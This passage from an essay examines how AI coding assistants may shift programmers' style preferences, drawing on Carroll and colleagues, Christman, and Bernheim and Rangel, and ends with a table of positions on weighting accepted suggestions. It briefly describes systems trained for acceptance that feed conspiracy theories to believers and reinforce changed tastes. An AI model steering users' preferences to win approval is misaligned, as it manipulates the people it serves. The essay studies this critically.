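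These toy examples use invented numbers, so they show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would in a coding assistant. Carroll and colleagues argue that, even if the numbers are right, concluding that converting Bob is worthwhile assumes we can add up satisfaction over time and compare points between the two versions of Bob, and that both assumptions are controversial. They think designers will have to either accept a good deal of inaction or make difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other without a complete theory.

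Of the eight objectives, satisfaction with the next action seems closest to the reward for Cursor's Tab. A system with that objective leaves the original Bob alone but keeps showing conspiracy theories to a Bob who already believes them. Similarly, once a programmer's taste has changed, Tab's training rewards suggestions that fit the new taste.

### Without the assistant is not without influence

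Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing what happens with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Our earlier definition of a prior preference relies on the same kind of comparison. But as Christman points out, no person is self-made. Our programmer may prefer nested conditions because of a textbook, a senior colleague or an old team's rules. If that team had required early returns, the programmer's prior preference would be for early returns under the same definition.

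The choice of comparison matters too. Researchers who study influence on social media have compared recommendation systems with a feed in reverse chronological order, other recommenders, random selections and no platform at all. A coding assistant could also be compared with an older autocomplete tool. Even without the assistant, a programmer is still influenced by it if their colleagues use it. Someone who learned to program with an assistant has no earlier style to compare with.

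The comparison still helps find out what the company's product did, and the company should answer for that. It doesn't show that the earlier taste is more truly the programmer's own. If lessons from an assistant deserve less weight than lessons from a colleague, the reason must be a difference in how the two teach.

Learning a preference from an assistant plausibly differs from learning it from a colleague in a few ways. A colleague can explain why early returns are better and listen to objections, while an inline suggestion usually comes without reasons. The company may also train its model to get its suggestions accepted, whereas a colleague usually has less to gain from agreement. And a colleague influences one team, while a default model can push a huge number of people towards the same style. But plenty of colleagues insist on a style without explaining it, and an assistant could give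 reasons. These differences also matter more for a style that users prefer because it is familiar than for an idiom that prevents crashes, because fewer crashes are a good reason to change whoever suggested it.

### What to do with the three acceptances

None of these writers discusses this exact case, but their positions suggest different answers.

| Position | Safer idiom | Unread acceptance | Familiar style |
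|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier preference decides | Reward it only if preventing crashes was already the goal | Don't treat it as a preference | Don't reward it |
| The later preference decides | Reward it | Find out what the programmer thinks after reading | Reward it |
| The person must approve before and after | Reward it if they would have welcomed the lesson | Don't treat it as approval | Reward it only if they would have welcomed the change |
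| The way the preference formed decides (Christman) | Reward it | Don't treat it as a preference | Reward it if they wouldn't have resisted the change |
| Suspect choices don't count (Bernheim and Rangel) | Reward it and ignore the early rejections | Ignore it | Leave the styles unranked |
| There may be no underlying preference (Infante and colleagues) | Reward it, because crashes are plainly bad | Don't infer a taste from it | Don't assume there is a truer taste to restore |
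| No version of the person may lose out (Carroll and colleagues) | Reward it if every version values preventing crashes enough | Don't treat it as agreement | Stay silent if the versions disagree |

The positions agree most about code that people accept without reading. None gives a developer a good reason to treat that acceptance as evidence that the person likes the code. A company could therefore give less weight to acceptances in situations where people often don't read the code, without first settling which preferences have authority. It should be careful not to penalise people who read quickly because they have correctly learned that the tool is reliable.

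They also largely agree about the safer idiom, as long as the company has evidence that it prevents crashes and that the programmer cares about preventing them. Accepting the suggestion is not, by itself, evidence of either.

The real disagreement is about the familiar style. A developer can avoid some of it by offering more than one style. The assistant could occasionally show both styles, or let people choose one in the settings and change it later. This wouldn't satisfy a strict requirement that no possible version of the person lose out, but it would give people a chance to notice and resist a change in their taste. The assistant should also vary which style comes first, since people may take whatever is in front, as Joe does in the cafeteria.
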